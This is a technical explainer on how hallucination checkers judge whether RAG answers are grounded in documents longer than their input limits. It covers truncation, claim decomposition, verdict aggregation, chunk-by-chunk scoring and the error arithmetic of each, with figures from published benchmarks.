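# Checking whether an answer is grounded in documents too long for the checker to read

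## What a grounding checker does and why its input limit matters

A grounding checker is a model, or a procedure built around a model, that takes a source text and an answer and outputs a verdict on whether the source supports the answer. Developers use these checkers on the output of assistants that answer questions from documents. Such assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a user's question and a language model writes an answer from them. The model can still misstate the passages or add things they don't contain, which researchers call hallucination.

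Every checker has an input limit, the most text it can process at once, counting source and answer together. Many contracts, books and article collections exceed this limit, so the checker has to judge the answer after reading only part of the source.

### Grounding and truth

Grounding, which many papers call faithfulness or factual consistency, describes how an answer relates to a source text. *TRUE* (2022), which compares twelve checking methods on eleven datasets, counts a text as consistent when all its factual information agrees with the source, whether or not that information is true. Comparing an answer with a fixed text is a better-defined task than judging whether the answer is true in general, which depends on what the judge knows and believes.

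Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the same rule in *RAGTruth*, where human annotators marked every unsupported passage in nearly 18,000 answers by language models. If an answer said that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source data did not mention them, the annotators marked the claim as a hallucination, even though the restaurant may well take cards. By the same rule, an answer that repeats a mistake in the source is grounded.

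*Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination to include both contradicting the source and adding information that the source doesn't contain. In one RAGTruth item with a contradiction, the source gives weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, but the answer gives weeks 20 to 32. Niu and colleagues found additions much more common than contradictions, especially in question answering. A checker that can read only part of a document can't confirm that something is an addition, because the information might appear in the part it hasn't read.

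### Kinds of checker and their limits

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers can use one as a grounding checker by supplying the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, then using the probability of "implies" as the grounding score.

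Many entailment models are encoders, networks that process an input in both directions and produce labels instead of new text. Developers can also train an encoder directly on annotated answers. For *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) joined the source passages, question and answer into one sequence and trained an encoder to label each piece of the answer as supported or hallucinated. Their models are small, at 150 and 396 million parameters, and process 30 to 60 examples a second on a single graphics processor. Developers can instead use a language-model judge, a large general-purpose model that is given the source and the answer and instructed to compare them. It accepts far longer inputs, but each verdict costs more and takes longer.

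Developers count length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 67 novels that Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) collected for *One Thousand and One Pairs* average 98,587 words and 127,324 tokens, or about 1.3 tokens per word. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. The longest test texts in *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese and English fiction, average about 100,000 tokens with one model's tokenizer and 140,000 with another's. A document can therefore fit within one checker's limit but exceed another's, even when both limits are the same number of tokens.

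The limits have two causes. A standard network of this type compares every token with every other, so doubling the input quadruples that part of the computation. A network trained on sequences up to a certain length also tends to behave erratically at positions beyond it. BERT, the encoder behind many older checkers, stops at 512 tokens, as do most encoders since. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which takes 8,192. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extended an encoder of that type to 32,000. Large general-purpose models take much longer inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a context window of one million, and Google's *Long context* guide lists windows of one million or more for many Gemini models.

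Liu, He and colleagues put contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, clinical trial reports at 20,000 to 50,000 and some regulatory filings above 100,000. These are rules of thumb, and contracts vary widely in length. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, collected 607 non-disclosure agreements, which are short for contracts. They averaged about 2,250 tokens, but 86% still exceeded BERT's limit. Collections of documents are larger still. *From Local to Global* (2024) uses a set of news articles with about 1.7 million tokens. *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026) describes a set of 609 news articles with nearly 1.4 million tokens and a set of earnings-call transcripts with 232 million.

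Dividing a checker's input limit by a source's length gives the share of that source the checker could read at once. These shares are approximate because the token counts come from different tokenizers and don't include the space needed for the answer.

| Source | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 922,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement (2,250) | 23% | all | all | all |
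| Longer contract (20,000) | 3% | 41% | all | all |
| Average novel (127,000) | 0.4% | 6% | 25% | all |
| News collection (1.7 million) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 2% | 54% |

Most documents are shorter than this. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes a corpus that includes US patents and federal publications. The median document has 1,855 tokens, a little over one in six exceeds 8,000, and nearly one in 40 reaches 32,000. An 8,192-token checker could read most of these documents whole. The limit matters for the longer ones, and for assistants that answer from many documents together, because the combined length can exceed it.

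### Confirming support and denying it

A claim is a single self-contained statement taken from an answer. In the simplest case, a claim is supported if a passage in the document implies it. It is unsupported if no passage or combination of passages implies it. A checker may therefore need only one passage to confirm that a claim is supported, but it must search the whole document to conclude that the claim is unsupported.

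For each contract in ContractNLI, annotators labelled 17 fixed statements as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned, and marked the spans (sentences or list items) that justified the label. Koreeda and Manning defined this evidence only for entailed and contradicted statements, because a contract that never mentions something has no text to mark. The evidence is usually one or two spans. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), which reuses the dataset, counts 559,215 decisions about individual spans and 7,191 verdicts in the training portion, or about 78 spans per verdict. So an annotator can usually justify "entailed" by pointing to one or two spans, but has to rule out about 78 before choosing "not mentioned".

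A single clause can prove that a document contradicts a claim, but showing that the document never mentions the claim requires checking all of it. The label "unsupported" covers both cases. After reading 40% of a contract, a checker may have grounds for "supported" or "contradicted", but not for "not mentioned". The most it could properly output is "not found so far", which checkers with only two labels, supported and unsupported, cannot express.

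Even a clause that seems to confirm a claim may be qualified elsewhere in the document. Contracts often state a general rule and then make exceptions to it, a pattern that Koreeda and Manning call negation by exception. In 7% of the pairs of contract and statement they examined, the exception was in a different span from the rule, sometimes pages away, and 44% of the contracts had at least one such case. In 28% of the pairs, the evidence for a statement was dispersed, meaning that it lay in separate places. The asymmetry therefore holds cleanly for a plain statement of fact in a news article but less cleanly for a contract.

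### What truncation does to a contract

The simplest way to fit a long source into a checker's input limit is truncation, cutting off whatever exceeds the limit. Suppose a contract is 20,000 tokens long and the checker keeps the first 8,000. A clause near the start forbids the recipient from disclosing confidential information to anyone. Another clause, around token 14,000, lets the recipient share it with employees who need it. A third, around token 17,000, lets either party end the agreement on 30 days' notice.

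An assistant answers that either party may terminate on 30 days' notice, and that the recipient may not share the information even with its own employees. The checker flags the termination claim as unsupported because the truncated text contains no termination clause. This is a false alarm, since the claim is right. The checker passes the claim about employees, which is wrong, because the truncated text contains the general ban but not the exception. This is a missed error. Both verdicts are reasonable given the 8,000 tokens the checker received, but its output doesn't show the user that another 12,000 were cut.

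When a checker finds nothing relevant to a claim, it may flag the claim or, because it found no conflict, let it through. This determines whether its mistakes are mostly false alarms or missed errors. In tests by Liu, He and colleagues, a checker that truncated its input missed most of the errors.

### Measuring a checker

To measure a checker, researchers compare its verdicts with known labels. Take 1,000 claims, 900 of them supported, and a checker with these results:

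| | Flagged as unsupported | Passed as supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually unsupported | 70 | 30 (missed errors) | 100 |
| Actually supported | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 70 of 160, or 44%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Here it is 54%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (70%) and the share of supported claims that the checker passes (90%), here 80%.

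Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88%. A program that passes every claim would score 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss. The share of consistent summaries also varies widely between real datasets. In *TRUE*, annotators had judged 81.6% of the summaries in one dataset consistent with their sources and only 10.2% in another, so the program's accuracy on the two datasets would be those same percentages. *SummaC* (2021) used balanced accuracy as the main measure for this kind of checking, and *LongNovel* does too.

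F1 also has a weakness, which is that it changes with the proportion of unsupported claims. If half of the 1,000 claims were unsupported and the checker's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, its F1 would rise from 54% to 78% while its balanced accuracy stayed at 80%. This makes F1 scores hard to compare across datasets with different error rates. Balanced accuracy can make a checker look better than it is in ordinary use. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would catch 14 of them and raise 98 false alarms, so seven in eight of its flags would be wrong.

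Results on RAGTruth, where 43.1% of the answers contain a hallucination, show the trade-off between precision and recall. Kovács and Recski list a recall of 97.9% and a precision of 46.9% for a prompted GPT-4-turbo, which means it caught nearly every bad answer, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Their own larger encoder had a recall of 78% and a precision of 80%.

RAGTruth is a widely used benchmark with short inputs, which average 801 tokens and reach at most 2,632 by Kovács and Recski's count. A 512-token encoder could not read an average input whole, but a checker that takes 8,192 tokens can read every one, so a good score on RAGTruth doesn't show how well it handles long sources. Liu, He and colleagues report an F1 of 77.0% on RAGTruth for their 32,000-token checker and 79.2% for the LettuceDetect encoder. A buyer who chose by these scores would pick the model that has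 to truncate a typical contract.

Developers have four main ways to deal with a source that exceeds the limit. They can split the answer into claims and check each one separately. They can split the document into chunks, contiguous pieces short enough for the checker, then check against each chunk and combine the verdicts with an aggregation rule. They can retrieve the passages most relevant to each claim and check the claim against only those, which is called retrieve-then-verify. Or they can give the whole document to a long-context judge, a large language model whose input limit is high enough to fit it.

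## What follows from splitting the answer into claims

Developers split answers into claims, a step called claim decomposition, because a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported material. With only one verdict on the whole sentence, a user can't tell which part is unsupported.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the version of the method that most later checkers follow in *FActScore*. They had language models write short biographies and compared them with Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Annotators corrected the split, and others labelled every fact. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on which model wrote them, and checking a biography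 by hand cost $4. The researchers therefore also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and uses a language model to judge the fact against them.

### One sentence, step by step

A checker can't verify an atomic fact such as "He moved there in 1990" without knowing who "he" is and where "there" is. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, an extractor that resolves such references before splitting the answer into claims.

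The contract from the previous section has a general ban on disclosure, an exception for employees (near token 14,000) and a termination clause (near token 17,000). For example, a user asks about leaving the agreement and sharing information, and the answer includes this sentence: "It lets either party leave on 30 days' notice, which is generous, but bars the recipient from sharing the information even with its own employees." Claimify performs the first four steps below, and a grounding checker performs the last two.

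1. Software splits the answer into sentences and attaches context to each, such as the sentences before it.
2. A language model removes whatever nobody could verify. Here it drops "which is generous". A sentence with no verifiable content goes no further.
3. The model works out what "it" and "the information" refer to, and whether the grammar allows a second reading. If the question and context don't settle the meaning, Claimify discards the sentence.
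4. The model writes the claims: "The agreement lets either party terminate on 30 days' notice" and "The agreement bars the recipient from sharing the [confidential] information with its own employees". Square brackets mark words that the model inferred from the context.
5. The checker compares each claim with the source. The termination clause supports the first claim, and the exception contradicts the second.
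6. An aggregation rule combines the two verdicts into one for the answer.

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show how a claim about plastic bag bans in two states breaks down into ever smaller ones, ending with "California exists". They therefore grade extractors on whether the claims follow from the original text, cover all of it, and keep enough context, rather than on how small the claims are.

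On 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the sentence and its context, against 89% to 99% for three other extractors. Coverage was lower, with Claimify capturing 88% of the verifiable elements in the sentences and VeriScore, which is designed to keep only verifiable claims, capturing 56%. For a grounding checker, missing claims are a more serious fault than invented ones. An invented claim may cause a false alarm, which a user can look into, but a statement that the extractor leaves out never reaches the checker, so any error in it goes undetected. Discarding ambiguous sentences has the same effect unless the system shows the user which ones it skipped.

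*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. With one extractor, this removed an average of 1.2 of 43.5 claims. Deletion doesn't recover omitted claims, but omissions may be rare in a well-tuned system. In *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for veterinary answers, a manual review of 120 decompositions found problems in 11, mostly minor, and no omissions.

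### The source is as long as before

Splitting an answer into claims shortens the text being checked but not the source document. A 20,000-token contract and a 150-token answer make a 20,150-token input. Replacing the answer with one 20-token claim only reduces the input to 20,020 tokens. A checker with an 8,192-token limit has to truncate the contract in both cases, and if there are 20 claims, it processes the same truncated text 20 times.

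Splitting the answer into claims makes the other methods workable. The pieces of evidence for the example sentence are about 3,000 tokens apart. If a developer cuts the contract into 1,000-token chunks, no single chunk can imply the whole sentence, so a checker that works chunk by chunk would flag the sentence even if it were correct. After splitting, each claim can match a single chunk. Searching is also easier, because a query built from one claim has one topic.

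Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested how much this matching matters. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each one. Splitting improved a language model's verdicts on the rumours when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. When the researchers instead repeated the full block of evidence after every sub-claim, splitting did not improve the verdicts and often made them worse. The improvement is a best case, since people had picked the evidence and the model also received the correct label for each sub-claim. When a model predicted the labels, wrong ones made the final verdicts less accurate, but a checker that abstained when unsure reduced accuracy less than one that guessed.

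### Turning many verdicts into one

Under the strict rule, an answer passes only if every claim in it passes. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small grounding checkers, applies this rule in its tests of decomposition. *CREDENCE* (2026) extends it to three labels. The whole is refuted if any part is refuted; otherwise, it is undecided if any part is undecided. The strict rule is exactly right if an answer is just a list of separate statements and the checker makes no mistakes.

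Real checkers make mistakes, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of claims. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, all supported, and the checker wrongly flags 3% of supported claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.97^20, or 54%, so the strict rule flags 46% of such answers. With 35 claims, about the average for ChatGPT's biographies, it flags 66%. To wrongly flag only 5% of 20-claim answers, the checker could wrongly flag only about one supported claim in 400.

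Errors within one answer probably aren't independent, because several claims may depend on a clause that the checker misreads. The strict rule would flag 3% of faultless answers if the false alarms were always in the same few answers, and 60% if no two were ever in the same answer.

The main alternative is averaging. Min and colleagues score an answer by the fraction of its facts that are supported, then average the scores over all the answers a model gives. To turn one answer's score into a verdict, a developer has to choose a cutoff, which amounts to choosing how many failed claims to tolerate if each claim is judged yes or no. The table gives the share of 20-claim answers flagged at three cutoffs, for a checker that catches 70% of unsupported claims and has the same 3% false alarm rate, again assuming independent errors.

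| Flag the answer if | All claims supported | One unsupported | Three unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| any claim fails (strict rule) | 46% | 83% | 98% |
| two or more fail (average below 95%) | 12% | 34% | 86% |
| three or more fail (average below 90%) | 2% | 8% | 54% |

Accepting answers with one failed claim removes most of the false alarms but misses two-thirds of the answers with a single error. No cutoff avoids this tradeoff, so the remedy is either to lower the false alarm rate per claim or to show users the flagged claims instead of a verdict on the whole answer.

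Averages work better for comparing models over many answers, because false alarms and missed errors partly cancel out. The best automatic scores in *FActScore* came within two percentage points of the human ones. Averages can still mislead when most errors go in the same direction. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, but it mostly erred by passing unsupported facts, so its averages came out too high. An average also counts every claim equally. An answer with 19 correct details and an invented revenue figure scores 95%, and adding ten trivial but correct claims raises it to 97%.

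Many checkers output a probability for each claim, and the strict rule then means taking the lowest one. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses the harmonic mean instead, because one mistake by the checker can make the minimum badly wrong. If 19 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the minimum is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.91 and the harmonic mean is 0.50, which is the paper's cutoff for "supported".

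Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, adjust the scores before averaging them. They score the sentences of a summary rather than extracted claims. A parser divides the summary into phrase-sized units and arranges them in a tree that shows which units are central and which only add detail. Among 3,138 annotated sentences, errors were more common in those built from several units and in those less central to the summary.

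Their formula lowers the scores of such sentences. It takes a sentence's score *s*, which lies between 0 and 1, raises it to the power 1 + *m* − *x*, and then raises the result to the power 1 + *h*. Here *x* measures how central the sentence is, *m* is the average of *x* over the summary, and *h* is the height of the sentence's part of the tree. A sentence that scores 0.80, is 0.2 less central than average and has a height of 2 drops to 0.45. A sentence of average centrality with no internal structure (*h* = 0) stays at 0.80.

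Zhong and Litman used AUC, the chance that a checker scores a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one, to measure the effect of reweighting. Reweighting raised the AUC of the checker AlignScore from 77.5% to 81.2% on summaries of research papers and from 73.5% to 76.6% on 50 summaries of legal opinions. It changed almost nothing on short news summaries, because one to three sentences have little structure to use. Across the five datasets of one benchmark, AlignScore's average fell from 65.8% to 65.7%, while another checker, InFusE, improved from 60.8% to 62.6%. So the method helps with some long summaries but isn't a safe default. Its weights also reflect where errors tend to occur, which may not be where they matter most to a reader.

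### When splitting helps the checker

Hu and colleagues ran three extractors with three checkers on four datasets, and compared the results with those from checking the unsplit text. The table shows balanced accuracy on two of the datasets. AlignScore is the weakest of the three checkers and GPT-4o-mini the strongest.

| Text and checker | Unsplit | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
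| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. The table fits this only roughly, since GPT-4o-mini gains two points with VeriScore. It shows more clearly that FActScore, which splits most finely, does worst with both stronger checkers. Each extra claim is easier to judge but gives the extractor another chance to make a mistake. Hu and colleagues sort these mistakes into lost context, vague wording, needless fragments and changed meaning.

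To fix such mistakes, they had a language model look for them in each split and revise it. On the ChatGPT answers, this raised the result from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's splits and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's, both above the result without splitting. On a set of political claims, it added only about half a point.

Their pipeline searched the web or Wikipedia for every sub-claim, so poor search results account for some of the losses. *MiniCheck* avoids this problem by giving the checker the document. In that setting, splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, but cost two to four times as much. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

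That advice suits sources short enough to check in one go, but it may not suit longer ones, where the evidence for a compound sentence may not fit in any single input. Leaving such sentences whole can also hide unsupported parts. *CREDENCE* describes how strong support for two parts of a claim can mask a contradiction of the third, and an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found unsplit compound claims passing on partial evidence. But splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy in *Think Right, Not More* (2025), mainly because some questions led the model to focus on side issues.

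### Claims that need their neighbours

Some statements make sense only together. In one medical answer, one atomic claim is that a negative antibody test doesn't rule out a past hepatitis A infection, and the next gives the reason, that the antibodies may no longer be detectable. Another answer yields the claim "Option B is the correct answer", which can't be checked on its own.

Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, tested a unit larger than the atomic claim. Six annotators took 276 medical answers that physicians had already labelled as 5,755 atomic claims and grouped the claims into 2,524 "snippets", which keep a conclusion with its reasons or a list with its heading. Six language models then judged both versions from their own medical knowledge, without a source text, so the experiment measures how unit size affects judging truth and only indirectly how it affects judging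 grounding. All six models had a higher F1 for detecting false units when they judged snippets. GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.43 and the smallest model's from 0.24 to 0.28.

Part of this gap probably comes from the measure, because F1 rises with the share of errors. About 14% of the snippets were false, against 6.5% to 10% of the atomic claims. The example checker from the previous section would go from an F1 of 0.52 to 0.60 if the share of false units rose from 9% to 13.6%. On two other datasets, Iqbal and colleagues scored whole answers, so the share of errors was the same for both versions. Grouping atomic claims raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 0.69 to 0.72 on one of these datasets and left it unchanged on the other. However, those answers were mostly one sentence long, so there was little to split.

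How well snippets work also depends on who groups the claims. When GPT-5.4 did the grouping instead of people, only GPT-5.4 among the six models improved significantly over atomic claims, and four of the others did worse. Grouping cut the cost of checking, but the whole process cost 19% more when GPT-5.4 grouped the claims and 34% less when a small open model did.

A simpler fix is to keep the atomic claims, give the checker the question and the full answer with each one, and tell it to use them only to interpret the claim. This raised GPT-5.4's F1 on atomic claims to between 0.48 and 0.49 and removed most of the advantage of snippets. The extra text is a few hundred tokens, which is small compared with a long source.

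### Parts that pass while the whole fails

Suppose an answer states that a supplier must deliver spare parts within ten days. One clause of the contract requires the supplier to deliver spare parts but sets no deadline. Another sets a ten-day deadline for delivering manuals. A checker that looks separately for the duty and the deadline finds both and passes a claim that the contract doesn't support. The risk presumably grows with document length, since a longer document has more unrelated passages that could match a piece of the claim.

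In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) study this failure with small open models on four fact-checking datasets. They divide each claim into fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) and look for evidence for each slot. The worst case was on FEVER, a dataset of short claims that can usually be checked against one passage. Accuracy there fell from 88.7% when the model judged the claim directly to 61.1% with slots.

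The proposed repair is to check the evidence again against the full claim and revise the verdict to match. In the worst case, this brought accuracy back to 78.7%. Over the ten combinations of model and dataset where slots had lowered accuracy, it recovered 53% of the loss. Splitting into atomic claims, which can leave a short claim whole, did much better on FEVER, where the same model reached 93.3% accuracy. The rigid slots caused most of the damage there, but any extractor that separates a duty from its deadline can cause the same kind of error.

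Dey and Collomosse also add a final check for evidence patched together from different places. An entailment model compares the full claim with every three-sentence window of the evidence, and a fixed rule can overturn the earlier verdict. The share of "supported" verdicts whose cited text implies the claim rose in 10 of 12 combinations. For one model, it rose from 56% to 78% on a dataset of claims with several pieces of evidence. However, the check can reject correct claims whose support is dispersed, because no three-sentence window contains all of it. Neither repair is designed for cases where a passage implies the claim but a condition elsewhere overturns it, as happens with the rules and exceptions that Koreeda and Manning found in contracts.

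## What follows from checking the document piece by piece

A checker that judges each claim against every chunk of the source reads the whole source, unlike one that truncates it. But with 50 chunks, it has 50 chances to make a mistake on each claim, and it never reads two distant clauses together.

### Scoring every pair

Call the chunks *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and the sentences of the answer *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. An entailment model gives each pair a score *E*(*c*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ), the probability that the chunk implies the sentence. A sentence's support is its highest score over all the chunks, and the answer's score is the average support of its sentences:

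support(*s*ⱼ) = max over *i* of *E*(*c*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

score = (support(*s*₁) + … + support(*s*ₙ)) / *n*

The maximum suits the task because one passage is usually enough to confirm a claim.

*SummaC* applied this procedure to news summaries, with single sentences as chunks. One of its examples compares a three-sentence summary with a four-sentence article:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
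|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The bottom row averages 0.67. The third summary sentence has a maximum of 0.04, which shows that nothing in the article supports it. When the entailment model received the whole article and summary at once, it gave a 0.91 probability that the article implied the summary.

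*SummaC* also compares nine combinations of minimum, mean and maximum on six datasets of news summaries. Taking the maximum over the article and the mean over the summary gave the best balanced accuracy, 72.1%. Using the mean for both lowered it to 62.8%, presumably because most sentences in an article are unrelated to a given claim and pull its average down. Using the maximum over the article and the strict rule over the summary gave 68.8%.

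The number of comparisons is the number of chunks times the number of claims. Checking an answer with 20 claims against a 20,000-token contract split into 400-token chunks takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 runs of the entailment model. The runs don't depend on each other, so a developer can do many at once, but each one still takes computing time. On the same hardware, *SummaC*'s method processed about 430 news articles a minute, while a model that read each article once processed 6,200.

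### How large the chunks should be

Sentence-sized chunks suited the entailment models of 2021, which had mostly learned from pairs of short texts. *SummaC* tested a model trained only on MNLI, a standard set of such pairs. Its balanced accuracy was 57.4% when it checked each summary sentence against the full article and 70.3% when it used one article sentence at a time. A model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking set with closely matched examples, did slightly better with the full article (73.1%) than with single sentences (72.1%). So splitting the article partly made up for a weakness that better training could remove.

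In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) saw a similar pattern with SeNtLI, a model they trained on five datasets of short text pairs. When claims were short, SeNtLI performed well on sources longer than its training examples until the sources approached its 512-token limit. When sources exceeded the limit, splitting them into sentences raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.41.

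Later systems kept the maximum but used larger chunks. In *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a checker called SCALE that uses chunks of 512 tokens. It asks a language model whether a chunk implies a sentence and converts the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score. They tested it on ScreenEval, a dataset they made from 52 television scripts averaging 6,073 tokens, with human labels for 624 summary sentences. SCALE had an AUC of 76.1%. Two checkers that split the scripts into sentences did no better than chance: one from *SummaC* had an AUC of 50.9%, and SeNtLI had 42.2%.

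SCALE uses a different model from the other two, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chunk size. But when Lattimer and colleagues varied only SCALE's chunk size, its AUC rose sharply as chunks grew to about 1,000 tokens, while its running time fell. One likely reason for the higher AUC is that a line of dialogue means little without the lines around it. Another is that larger chunks require fewer comparisons. An average script has 309 utterances but only about 12 chunks of 512 tokens, so a checker that works line by line has about 25 times as many chances to find support by mistake.

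AlignScore, also from 2023, uses chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the same maximum and average (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). *MiniCheck* takes the maximum over source documents, on the assumption that a single document can support any supported sentence.

The main novelty of *MiniCheck* was its training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, then wrote a document containing all the pairs. Leaving out one sentence produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. A model with 770 million parameters, trained partly on such examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on a benchmark of human-labelled claims. GPT-4 scored 75.3% at more than 400 times the cost. The synthetic documents averaged fewer than 200 words, so training on them teaches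 a model to combine sentences within a passage, which doesn't help when the two sentences are in different chunks.

### Why the maximum rule loosens with length

The models in these tests are several generations old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the arithmetic of the maximum rule applies to any model. Suppose an answer contains an unsupported claim, and the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly finding support for it in each chunk. The claim passes if the checker makes this error on at least one chunk. With *n* chunks and independent errors, the chance that the claim passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

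The table gives results for sources cut into 400-token chunks. The last column assumes that the evidence for a supported claim is in one chunk and that the checker recognises this evidence 90% of the time.

| Source length | Chunks | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 20,000 tokens | 50 | 39% | 6% |
| 80,000 tokens | 200 | 87% | 1% |

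To keep missed errors at 5%, the checker's rate of wrongly finding support in a chunk would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% with 50 chunks and 0.03% with 200. False alarms become rarer as the source grows, because a mistake on an irrelevant chunk can lead the checker to accept a supported claim whose real evidence it missed. A developer who tracked only users' complaints about false alarms would think the checker did better on longer documents, when it was catching fewer errors.

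Wang and colleagues give an example of false support. A source says that Napoleon married the Archduchess Marie Louise, who was 18. AlignScore gave a correct claim about her age a score of 0.99, and the score only fell to 0.97 when the researchers changed her name in the claim to "Mari Louze". They then cleaned AlignScore's training data, added examples with altered names and numbers, and trained a new model. The new model gave the altered claim 0.44, and its average AUC over four benchmarks was 83.1%, against 79.6% for AlignScore.

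Their tests include a rough check on length, using research papers of up to 4,000 or up to 16,000 tokens. With the longer limit, AlignScore's AUC fell from 62.4% to 59.4% on one task but rose from 71.8% to 75.2% on another. The new model's AUC fell on both, from 71.4% to 60.7% and from 82.5% to 79.6%. AUC therefore fell in three of the four comparisons, as the calculation predicts.

Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. If an answer falsely claims that a contract requires 60 days' notice for termination, the checker is very unlikely to find support in a chunk about governing law, but it might in a clause requiring 60 days' notice of a price change. False support therefore clusters in passages that resemble the claim, and a model that misreads one of them will probably misread near copies of it too. With 50 chunks and a 1% false-support rate per chunk, the share of unsupported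 claims that pass could range from 1%, if the errors always fall on the same claims, to 50%, if no claim receives more than one error.

As a case in between, suppose that only one unsupported claim in ten resembles anything in the source, and that each chunk wrongly supports such a claim 10% of the time, so the average rate is still 1%. The share of unsupported claims that pass is 4% with 5 chunks and levels off at 10% by 50 chunks. So in practice, the number of similar passages may matter more than the document's length. A bundle of contracts written from the same template could be harder for this method than a longer but more varied book.

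### When chunks disagree

The checker may also reach opposite verdicts on the same claim from two different chunks. In the example contract, the chunk with the general ban, read alone, seems to support the false claim that the recipient may not share the information even with its own employees, while the chunk with the exception contradicts it. A rule that uses only the highest support score passes the claim. The checker then misses the same error as it did with truncation, even though it has read the entire contract.

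SeNtLI takes the highest score for each label over all the sentences. It outputs "entailment" or "contradiction", whichever is higher, or "neutral" if neither exceeds 0.5. When one clause supports a claim and another contradicts it, the verdict therefore depends on which clause scores higher. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead labels a claim as contradicted if any chunk contradicts it, no matter how many chunks support it. This rule catches the false claim about employees, but it also flags the true claim that the recipient may share the information with employees who need it, because the ban contradicts that claim when read alone.

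If the checker flags a claim whenever any chunk seems to contradict it, longer documents cause more false alarms rather than more missed errors. Suppose the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a contradiction in each chunk, and these errors are independent. It will then flag 39% of supported claims with 50 chunks and 87% with 200.

Changing the rule can't settle a case like the one about employees, because the model has to read the ban and the exception together. SeNtLI has an optional second step that joins the sentences with the strongest support scores and those with the strongest contradiction scores into a short new source, then judges the claim against it. Schuster and colleagues tested this on ContractNLI with a version of the model not trained on contracts. Using five sentences of each kind raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.40 for contradicted statements and from 0.57 to 0.65 for entailed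 ones.

For a version trained on ContractNLI, the average of the two F1 scores rose only from 0.637 to 0.639 with one sentence of each kind and fell to 0.619 with five. The second step also works only if the model scores both clauses highly enough to select them.

### Looking beyond the highest score

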